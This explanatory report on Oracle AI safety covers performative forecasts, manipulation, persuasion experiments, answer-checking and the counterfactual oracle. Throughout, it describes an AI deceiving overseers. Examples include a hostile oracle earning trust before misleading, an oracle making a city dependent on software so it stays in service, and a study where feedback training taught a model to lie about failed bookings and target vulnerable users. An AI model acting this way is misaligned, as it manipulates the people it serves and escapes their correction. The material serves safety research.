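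Cases like this are common. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a reaction function drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, with probability one no report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both best-scoring and self-consistent. The condition for the Brier loss suggests why, since an honest report can be optimal only if the reaction function happens to have zero slope at that report or the report happens to be exactly one half.

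They also prove limits on the size of the error. For the Brier loss and an event that either happens or does not, the best-scoring report differs from the true probability by at most L/2, where L is the steepest slope of the reaction function. For the failing firm, L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. If L is less than 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the best-scoring report lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. For the firm, this limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. These limits are therefore reassuring only when the forecast has a weak influence on the event.

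The size of the error depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Developers train today's language models with a loss that is the negative of this score. A forecaster that claims certainty and is wrong scores minus infinity, and the limit on the error falls to about 0.22 times the steepest slope. An oracle maximising its expected logarithmic score would report that the firm fails with probability 0.82, and the true probability would be 0.71. This is better than 1.0 and 0.8, but the forecast is still 11 percentage points too high, and the firm is still more likely to fail than after an honest forecast.

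For events with two outcomes, a designer can do much better. The factor (p − ½) in the condition for the Brier loss comes from the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, which replace it with a constant that the designer can make as small as they like, provided they know how steep the reaction function can get. But such a rule makes accuracy matter a great deal for some probabilities and hardly at all for others. A human expert paid by this rule might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained this way might forecast poorly wherever accuracy matters little to its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy.

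Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. If an oracle must predict whether the firm will survive, be sold or close, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness. When the reaction is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is at least proportional to the reaction's strength.

One simulation tested 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five outcomes to see how large errors might typically be, and 948 gave usable results. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about what you get by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Random functions may not resemble how real readers react, so this is weak evidence of how far off a deployed oracle would be, but it does suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived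 cases.

In an earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions, but he constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this. His model covers only events with two outcomes, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that it assumes particular forms of the reaction function.

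### Several forecasts that would each come true

The failing firm has only one forecast that would still be accurate once announced, so its owners could agree on what they want from the oracle. Other reaction functions cross the diagonal several times, and each crossing is a forecast that would come true if the oracle announced it. Jobst Heitzig's *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. In this example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true.

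A perfectly honest oracle must still choose among these three forecasts. If its makers score it by Brier loss, a self-consistent forecast p incurs no penalty for misreporting, so its expected loss is just p(1 − p). This is 0.09 at 0.1, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9. A score-seeking oracle therefore avoids 0.8 but does equally well by telling the founder that she will probably fail or that she will probably succeed, though the difference presumably matters to her. Any small additional preference in the system could decide which forecast she gets, and nobody checking the forecasts against the results would find anything wrong. Heitzig regards this freedom to choose as the real danger and proposes that an oracle report a set of values instead of a single one.

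The tie holds only among honest forecasts. In Heitzig's explicit reaction function for the start-up, a forecast of 0 leads to success with probability 0.05 and a forecast of 1 with probability 0.95. Either forecast has an expected loss of 0.05, lower than any of the three honest ones. An oracle that optimizes only its score would therefore forecast certain failure or certain success.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Their reaction function is

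R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Among these, 0.1 and 0.9 again tie for the lowest Brier loss. But here the two extremes are not equally attractive to an oracle that may also lie. A forecast of 1 produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected loss of 0.054, which is the lowest that any forecast can earn under this function. Reports near the calm end cannot get below about 0.078. The readers of this newspaper could have had a bank with a 10 per cent chance of a run, and the scoring rule favours the answer that almost guarantees one.

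This pattern extends beyond the Brier loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast of an event with two outcomes is always either the lowest or the highest such forecast, depending on the rule.

Even when an oracle ignores its score and pursues no goal, the founder's chance of success can depend on the forecast the oracle starts from. Suppose it starts from 0.4, the chance of success in Heitzig's example if the founder gets no answer, and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the forecast would produce. The forecasts run 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on down to 0.1. If it starts just above 0.8, they climb to 0.9 instead. The forecast 0.8 is self-consistent but unstable. The reaction function has a slope of about 1.17 there, so revisions move any nearby forecast further away.

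### Learning and steering

In 2020, the machine learning researchers Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced performative prediction, a framework for studying the same problem. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts. The framework concerns models that make predictions about many individuals, such as borrowers or students. It replaces the reaction function with a distribution map, which gives the data that result from using a particular model.

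The framework distinguishes two ways a model can be the best available. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that arise while the first model is in use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that would arise if that other model were in use instead. In the example of the failing firm, 0.6 is stable and 1.0 is optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

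Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this distinction to separate learning from steering. A model can lower its loss by fitting the world as it is, which is learning, or by moving the world to a state where its loss is lower, which is steering. Suppose the oracle has been publishing 0.6 about firms like the one in the example and switches to 1.0. If suppliers and lenders did not react to the change, 60 per cent of the firms would still fail and the expected loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.40, so as learning the switch is a serious mistake. But they do react, failures rise to 80 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.20, an improvement due entirely to steering.

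Developers commonly deal with a changing world by retraining a model on recent data, which leads towards a stable model. If the oracle's makers start with the failure rate of 0.3 and keep publishing the rate they last observed, the forecasts run 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, 0.5625 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time. Perdomo and his co-authors proved more generally that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For one forecast scored by Brier loss, it is enough that the slope of the reaction function stays below 1.

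Finding an optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. Makers can check stability by testing whether another model would fit the data they already have better, but those data generally don't show how the world would react to a model that nobody has tried. To steer outcomes, an oracle would therefore need either experience with different forecasts or a good general understanding of how people behave. That requirement is an obstacle for a simple forecasting program, but much less of one for a system that understands depositors well enough to predict bank runs.

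### Forecasts that pass every test

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasters can always efficiently learn to be calibrated, however readers react. His result does not require readers' reactions to vary continuously with the forecast, so it covers cases the 1954 theorem does not.

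The method uses algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. These algorithms stay calibrated in the long run against any opponent, including readers who react to the forecasts. After n rounds, the forecaster uses one of its earlier prediction rules, chosen at random. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary statistics.

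The random choice makes this possible without a self-consistent forecast. In the school example, the forecaster can give a number slightly below 0.6 half the time, so that counsellors help and the student finishes with probability 0.7. The other half of the time it gives 0.6, so counsellors do nothing and the probability is 0.5. The average forecast and the average result are then both about 0.6. The forecasts also pass finer tests, as long as those tests treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

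Perdomo then shows that such forecasts can be nearly worthless. Suppose that when the forecast is p, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Again no single forecast is self-consistent, but a forecaster that switches between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated. Its expected Brier loss is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting a fair coin toss and roughly the highest any forecast can have here. A forecaster that always said 0 or always said 1 would have an expected loss of 0.01.

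Perdomo concludes that accuracy on the data is not enough, and that a good predictor should actively steer outcomes. This seems right if the aim is a low loss, but steering is what an oracle's designers fear. In his example, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same Brier loss, although one almost prevents the event and the other almost guarantees it. If the event is a bank failure, somebody has to decide which forecast is better on grounds other than the Brier loss. He points out that designers can choose a loss function that favours particular outcomes. But a system trained on such a loss has a goal for the world, which an oracle was not supposed to have.

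In medicine, accurate predictions could do harm even if the system making them has no motive. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The hospital then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited don't receive it and die sooner, as the model predicted.

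The example is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues support it with theorems and numerical experiments, not patient records. They note that doctors use some real scores this way, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

The usual checks could make the policy look like a success. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who survived above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. When it treats everyone, 60 per cent of the slow group and 40 per cent of the fast group survive for six months, and the AUC is 0.60. After it stops treating the fast group, only 20 per cent of that group survive, and the AUC rises to 0.71.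 The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

The AUC can also rise when the model helps patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and now used the model to treat the slow group, the AUC would rise and any patients who responded to treatment would benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore argue that the AUC means little unless one knows whom the hospital treated before.

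A calibration check would expose the problem in this example at first, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival for the fast group and only 20 per cent survive. But the paper also proves that, in its setting, a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so requiring calibration at both stages would rule out every useful model. A common response to a loss of calibration is to update the model on recent data. The updated model would predict 20 per cent survival for the fast group, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and 20 per cent would survive. The prediction would then be self-consistent, so further accuracy checks would find nothing wrong.

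## How answers can persuade and mislead, and what has been measured

A reaction function describes how readers respond to a number, but an oracle that writes sentences can also influence that response. How much control this gives the oracle depends on how easily words change what people believe and do. Researchers have measured this for current language models in conversations with tens of thousands of people.

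### What counts as manipulation

Every useful answer influences its reader, so a definition of manipulation has to distinguish it from other kinds of influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and builds on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward during training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some objective. This does not imply that the system is conscious. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

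Each criterion is hard to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent excludes such accidents, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. One promising approach defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This suggests testing an oracle by changing how simulated readers respond and checking whether its answers change too.

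Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows and does not agree is being coerced. But asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. For instance, an oracle might openly say it wants a reader's trust and still mislead her about everything else.

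Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires a view on what would have happened without it and on which changes in a person are bad. A program that chooses maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what students believe.

Manipulation can be defined as influence that serves the system's own objective in ways readers do not see or would not accept. This definition combines incentive with covertness but does not require harm, so an oracle can manipulate a reader into something that happens to be good for her. Whether some ordinary-looking answers meet the definition depends heavily on facts outside the text.

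Suppose the city treasurer asks about her bank, and the oracle lists the bank's bad loans, its falling share price and the resignation of its finance director. All of this is true, but the oracle leaves out that a larger bank has guaranteed the deposits. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. The treasurer can't tell from the answer that anything is missing. But every answer omits something, and a hurried human analyst might have left out the guarantee too. The answer is manipulative if the oracle chose these facts because of how the treasurer would react and gained from that reaction.

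Flattery is harder to classify, because the reader may know about it and enjoy it. An investor who asks for encouragement before a difficult meeting has agreed to some influence. If she asks whether her plan is sound and a system trained to win approval praises it, she hasn't agreed to that influence. Knowing that the system tends to flatter doesn't help her much, because she still can't tell which praise is deserved.

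Suppose a mayor asks an oracle how to prevent a water shortage and receives a plan that works. The plan relies on control software that only the oracle can maintain, but the answer does not mention this. The omission could be innocent, since the mayor asked only about water. But if the oracle has a goal that it can pursue only while it stays in service, it could have chosen this plan because the city would then depend on it. The answer would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, an investigator would have to know how the oracle selects its answers, or test whether it still recommends the plan when the software gives it no advantage.

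### Routes from an answer to its reader

Most of the ways that writers on Oracle AI describe for answers to persuade or mislead require no false statements. An oracle must choose what to include and how to present it, and no wording is neutral. For example, "one patient in ten dies" and "nine in ten survive" describe the same treatment but may lead to different decisions. Trust can also build up over many answers, because each correct answer gives readers a reason to check the next one less carefully.

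An answer can also appeal to something the reader wants. Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that even an altruistic keeper is vulnerable to this. He expected a capable oracle to exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses more skillfully than any human. He suggested picturing it as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed.

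Some advice has consequences that the reader cannot check. An engineer may follow a design for a new reactor without understanding why it works, and so miss a flaw that will appear in ten years. Readers can also become dependent on an oracle even when all its answers are good. A city that has planned its budgets with an oracle for a decade may no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it, and its officials will then be reluctant to believe anything that would force them to switch it off.

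The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could persuade people to release it was Yudkowsky's series of role-played experiments. He persuaded three of five gatekeepers to release him, although each would have earned $10 by refusing. Five games between people with so little at stake are very weak evidence of how often anyone would release a dangerous machine.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also warns that training on human feedback teaches an AI social engineering. This was a conjecture in 2013, and researchers have since tested it on language models.

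### Training on readers' reactions

Early evidence came from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Williams and Carroll cite studies from 2022 and 2023 which found that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, with some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. They also cite a 2024 study in which such training led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. Their own experiment showed that a model could learn to target the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable. It also tested how far beyond flattery a model's behaviour would go under such training.

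Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on approval or disapproval from simulated users. Problems appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. It also learned to leave out the bad consequences when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views.

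The usual remedies worked badly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought it had worked. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy.

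Williams and Carroll wrote the rules for when their simulated users gave approval, so the results do not show how often real people reward manipulation. In one setting, which they describe as unrealistic, users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the model well.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

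From a set of candidate replies, the system sends the one it predicts will have the greatest effect on the reader, which is a small working version of the choice that worries writers on Oracle AI. Selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points on average. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

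Using the reward model lowered the proportion of accurate claims by the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points, although it was not designed to favour false claims. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised that proportion by 4.9 points and hardly changed their persuasiveness.

### The loss of accuracy

Accuracy fell more sharply when the researchers changed the instructions. They randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective, providing a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Under the fact-heavy instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. An automated fact-checker rated 62 per cent of them accurate, compared with 78 per cent of its claims under other instructions. Across all models and conditions,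 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate. The automated ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more false ones increased persuasion. More likely, a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs short of true ones and adds false ones.

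Scoring an oracle on readers' reactions could make it less accurate even if it gained nothing from deceiving anyone, because the score might reward something that tends to come with errors. An accuracy score would penalise those errors, but only if somebody found them.

### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with people who are good at persuasion, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

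The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to finalists and semi-finalists of major international debating competitions, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

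| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a single experiment, and the other figures combine data from all three. No individual human reliably beat the AI. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

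The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message and answered almost immediately, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

The proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. This suggests that readers may not notice when an oracle misleads them. However, the participants were survey workers with no money at stake, and a treasurer responsible for a city's deposits would presumably look things up.

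The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation with an AI therefore has a small lasting effect, but an oracle may talk to the same official every week for years, and nobody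 tested such repeated persuasion.

In all of these experiments, researchers had told the AI to persuade, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a system would persuade anyone without such an instruction. The participants also had not come for advice. An experiment by Shen and colleagues, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), is closer to an oracle's situation. In it, AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, though the reported changes are short-term.

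### From current models to far more capable ones

These results support only limited conclusions about a superintelligent oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points of persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, so size was not the main influence. Giving the models information about the listener added less than half a point on average, which is some evidence against the fear that an AI will find the argument that works on a particular person.

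Linear extrapolation from existing models may not accurately predict how persuasive a system would be if it understood people much better than those models do. Personal information may help little because current models cannot use it well. Alternatively, there may be firm limits on how much conversation can persuade anyone, as some theories of communication suggest, and a more capable system would soon reach them. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

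An average shift of 13 points among strangers discussing government policy cannot be converted into a probability that a trained keeper will release a dangerous machine. People risk little by changing their opinions about such policies, and few participants had to act on theirs. However, an oracle with many readers may not need large effects. If a bank will fail once 10 per cent of its depositors withdraw their savings, changing the minds of a few per cent of them could decide whether it fails.

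In the experiments, models from 2025 and early 2026 were more persuasive in text than the people tested, without any training aimed specifically at persuasion. These results rule out the assumption that persuading people in text is a special human skill that machines will find hard to learn.

### Checking the answers

Readers could instead check the oracle's answers rather than rely on their own judgement. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes checking a random sample. The oracle's owners ask only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick the sample, perhaps a thousand answers, and test each one exhaustively. They must pick it afterwards, because an oracle that could predict which questions they would test might answer only those honestly.

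Testing a random sample of an oracle's answers works well for detecting frequent errors. If 0.3 per cent of the answers were wrong, a thousand tests would find at least one error with about 95 per cent probability, however many answers the oracle had given. But if the oracle misled its readers once in a million answers, a thousand tests would have only a one in a thousand chance of including that answer. Random testing can therefore show that an oracle is usually accurate, but it is much less effective at ruling out a rare lie on the most important question.

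Testing might still deter such a lie. Suppose an honest answer earns the oracle a reward of 1, a misleading answer that works earns 10, and the owners check one answer in a hundred. A misleading answer then earns 9.9 on average before any penalty, so the penalty for a detected lie must exceed 890 for honesty to be the better choice. A shutdown might be that large a loss for an oracle with long-term plans. For an oracle that cares only about the current episode, the owners would have to build the penalty into its reward.

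Checking works best when an answer is much easier to verify than to find. Anyone can multiply two large numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. The method works less well for the following kinds of answer, which are also the ones that give an oracle most influence:

- A forecast that readers have acted on comes with only one outcome. The owners can check whether the bank failed, but not whether it would have failed if the oracle had given a different answer.
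- A selective answer passes any test of its individual statements. The checker has to find what is missing, which may require as much knowledge as writing the answer.
- A complicated design may contain a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. Its designer needs to know of one such condition, while a checker may have to search through all of them.

Limiting the oracle to questions that people could answer themselves would also make it less useful. It would save its owners time, but they could not ask it the questions for which they wanted a superintelligence. If they later asked those questions anyway, its record on the easier ones would be weaker evidence that its answers could be trusted, because the oracle might distinguish the two kinds of question and answer them differently. A reader who checks the answers she understands and trusts the rest is not protected from misleading answers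 to the questions she is least able to judge.

The same paper suggests asking several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would work only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and they do not know each other's. This is a good defence against made-up facts, because there are so many to choose from, but a poor one against self-fulfilling forecasts. In the example of the newspaper whose AI predicts a bank run, a forecast of 1 has the lowest expected loss. Several oracles trained on that score could each work this out alone, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

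### Games with dishonest advisers

If readers cannot check an answer, they must decide whether to trust the oracle that gave it. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed studying this decision in chess, where machines already play far better than people (*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, 2020). A player receives advice from an oracle that wants her to win or from one that wants her to lose. She knows the probability of each but not which one she has, and the odds are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

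They suggest training four AI systems through repeated play: the player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent that has never encountered oracles. The player chooses a move before seeing the advice and may then keep it or switch to a suggested move, which lets researchers measure the advice's influence. A central result would be the level of distrust at which the player stops listening. If she ignored every oracle with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, the prospects for using powerful oracles would be worse than if her threshold were 20 per cent.

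Sometimes a player should follow advice that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of N doors, the player can open only one, and the oracle knows where the prize is. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, she wins with probability p by following its advice and 1/N by guessing at random. She should therefore listen whenever p is greater than 1/N, which is only 10 per cent for ten doors. The same reasoning applies in a chess position that she would almost certainly lose without help, so Miller and colleagues recommend tracking her estimated chance of winning and checking how it relates to when she takes advice.

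In another of their games, the player can learn from the oracle's first suggestion whether to trust its second. She opens two doors, one after the other, and receives advice before each. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the large prize first, but a hostile oracle would never do so, because afterwards it could at most keep her from the small prize. A player who finds the large prize can therefore trust the next suggestion. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning that the two types of oracle behave differently enough for the player to tell them apart.

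In a slightly different version of the game, one door hides a trap that does far more damage than the large prize is worth, but only if the player opens it second. A hostile oracle will direct her to the large prize first so that she trusts its second suggestion. It would copy anything a friendly oracle could do to win her trust, so the separating equilibrium disappears. A record of good advice is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest adviser would have lost more than it gained by giving the same advice. For example, a hostile oracle that expects to advise a city on parking for ten years and then on defence has reason to give good advice about parking, because doing so could lead the city to trust its advice on defence.

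Distrust also changes what a friendly oracle should say. The best chess move may look strange to a human, and a suspicious player will reject it. The oracle may therefore help her more by suggesting a slightly weaker move that she can understand. It then chooses its advice partly for the effect on her beliefs, even though its only goal is to help her. A rule forbidding oracles to consider how readers will react would exclude this kind of help along with manipulation.

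Miller and colleagues did not train any oracles or report any results. Chess players on LessWrong later tried the idea informally, with people writing the advice. *Deception Chess* describes a game in which a human played against the chess program Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones, whose roles an outsider had assigned in secret. *AI debate* invited amateur players to read an argument between a truthful and a deceptive "AI", guess which was which, and choose a move. One game and an open invitation cannot show how often good players would detect deception. The people pretending to be oracles were also not much better at chess than the players they advised.

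Chess would be a limited test even with trained machines. Miller and colleagues concede that it offers no useful practice against an oracle that can get people to act against what they would ordinarily see as their own interests. They also worry that developers who outwit a chess oracle might become overconfident. Chess also gives feedback that many decisions do not. A player who loses can study the game and find the bad move, but a treasurer who moved a city's money out of a bank may never learn whether the bank would have survived if she had left it there.

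## Scoring the oracle only on answers nobody reads

A treasurer who cannot check an oracle's answer, or infer its honesty from a record of good advice, would be safer with one that gains nothing by misleading her. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle is an attempt at this. It earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Its owners do read most of its answers, and those answers describe what would have happened if nobody had read them, which is why the oracle is called counterfactual.

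### One episode, step by step

Suppose a lender asks how likely a firm is to fail within a year. The episode runs like this:

1. The oracle gives its answer, but nobody can see it yet.
2. A random device decides whether the answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this event erasure. It is rare, with a probability of, say, one in a hundred, and the oracle can neither predict nor influence it.
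3. If erasure occurs, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits a year, records whether the firm failed, and rewards the oracle for the quality of its forecast.
4. If erasure does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its owners shut it down. Only then does the lender read the answer.

The order of these steps matters. If the draw came first and the oracle learned the result, it would know in most episodes that every answer earns zero, and it would have no reason to give a good one. The zero comes before the reading so that nothing the lender does can change the reward. (The word "erasure" is slightly misleading, because the automatic system has to keep the answer in order to score it.)

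The drawback is that one time in a hundred the lender sees a blank screen and must decide without the oracle's help. The owners have to accept this even when the question is urgent, because if they opened hidden answers whenever they felt desperate, the oracle could again gain from its effect on them.

### Why the oracle predicts the unread outcome

Let F be the outcome that the automatic system measures, o the oracle's answer, and S a proper scoring rule. Let I_E equal 1 if erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is then I_E · S(F, o). If E on its own stands for erasure, and E( ) with brackets for an expected value, the expected reward is

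P(E) · E(S(F, o) | E) + (1 − P(E)) · 0.

The second term is zero because an answer that is read scores zero, whatever it says. Any other score would work equally well, provided it was the same whatever the answer said and whatever readers did with it.

In the first term, P(E) is constant only if the oracle cannot affect the draw. If a nervous operator tended to hide alarming forecasts, an oracle with positive scores would gain by sounding alarming, because only hidden answers earn points. If its scores were negative, as when the score is a loss with a minus sign, it would do better by sounding reassuring, because an answer that is read scores zero.

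With P(E) constant, the oracle maximises its expected score given erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke use the scores that come from a strictly convex curve g,

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

which are highest on average when the answer equals the expected outcome. In an erased episode the expected outcome is m = E(F | E), so the best answer is o = E(F | E).

This step assumes that m does not depend on o, which holds if nobody reads the hidden answer and the scoring machine does nothing except score it. For an ordinary oracle m does move with o, and the slope of the expected score as o changes is

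(m − o)g″(o) + m′(o)g′(o).

The term (m − o)g″(o) pulls the answer towards the true expected outcome. The term m′(o)g′(o) rewards influencing that outcome, and erasure sets it to zero. The derivation also assumes that the oracle optimises only for reward in the current episode. Otherwise it could use the answers that people read to steer their later questions.

P(E) does not appear in the result, so an ideal maximiser gives the same answer whether erasure happens half the time or once in a million questions.

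In the earlier example, the firm fails with probability 0.3 if nobody publishes a forecast and with probability 0.3 + 0.5p if someone publishes a forecast of p. The counterfactual oracle therefore outputs 0.3. Publishing that answer raises the true probability to 0.45.

| What the oracle is built to give | Published forecast | True probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest expected Brier loss on published forecasts | 1.0 | 0.80 |
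| A self-consistent forecast | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The outcome if nobody reads the forecast | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The counterfactual forecast is wrong by 15 percentage points, yet it does the firm the least harm, partly by luck. In Heitzig's example of the founder and her start-up, the chance of success is 0.4 without any answer, and publishing 0.4 lowers it to 0.31. The oracle did not choose this effect. An oracle free to pick among the three self-consistent forecasts for her start-up could have picked the one it preferred, but a counterfactual oracle has only one best answer, which is determined by what would happen if nobody read it.

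### A small experiment

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on a neural network that had one hidden layer of 128 units and forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast o, a company earned its ordinary profit u. If people read it, the company earned 0.7u + 0.6o, so optimistic forecasts raised profits. The network's error went to zero on erased episodes, as the derivation predicts, but not on the forecasts that people read.

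The remaining error follows from the formula. Once the network forecasts u exactly, a company whose forecast people have read earns 0.7u + 0.6u = 1.3u, 30 per cent more than the network forecast. If the ordinary profits were the whole numbers from 0 to 25, for instance, the average squared error on read forecasts would settle at about 19, and further training would not reduce it.

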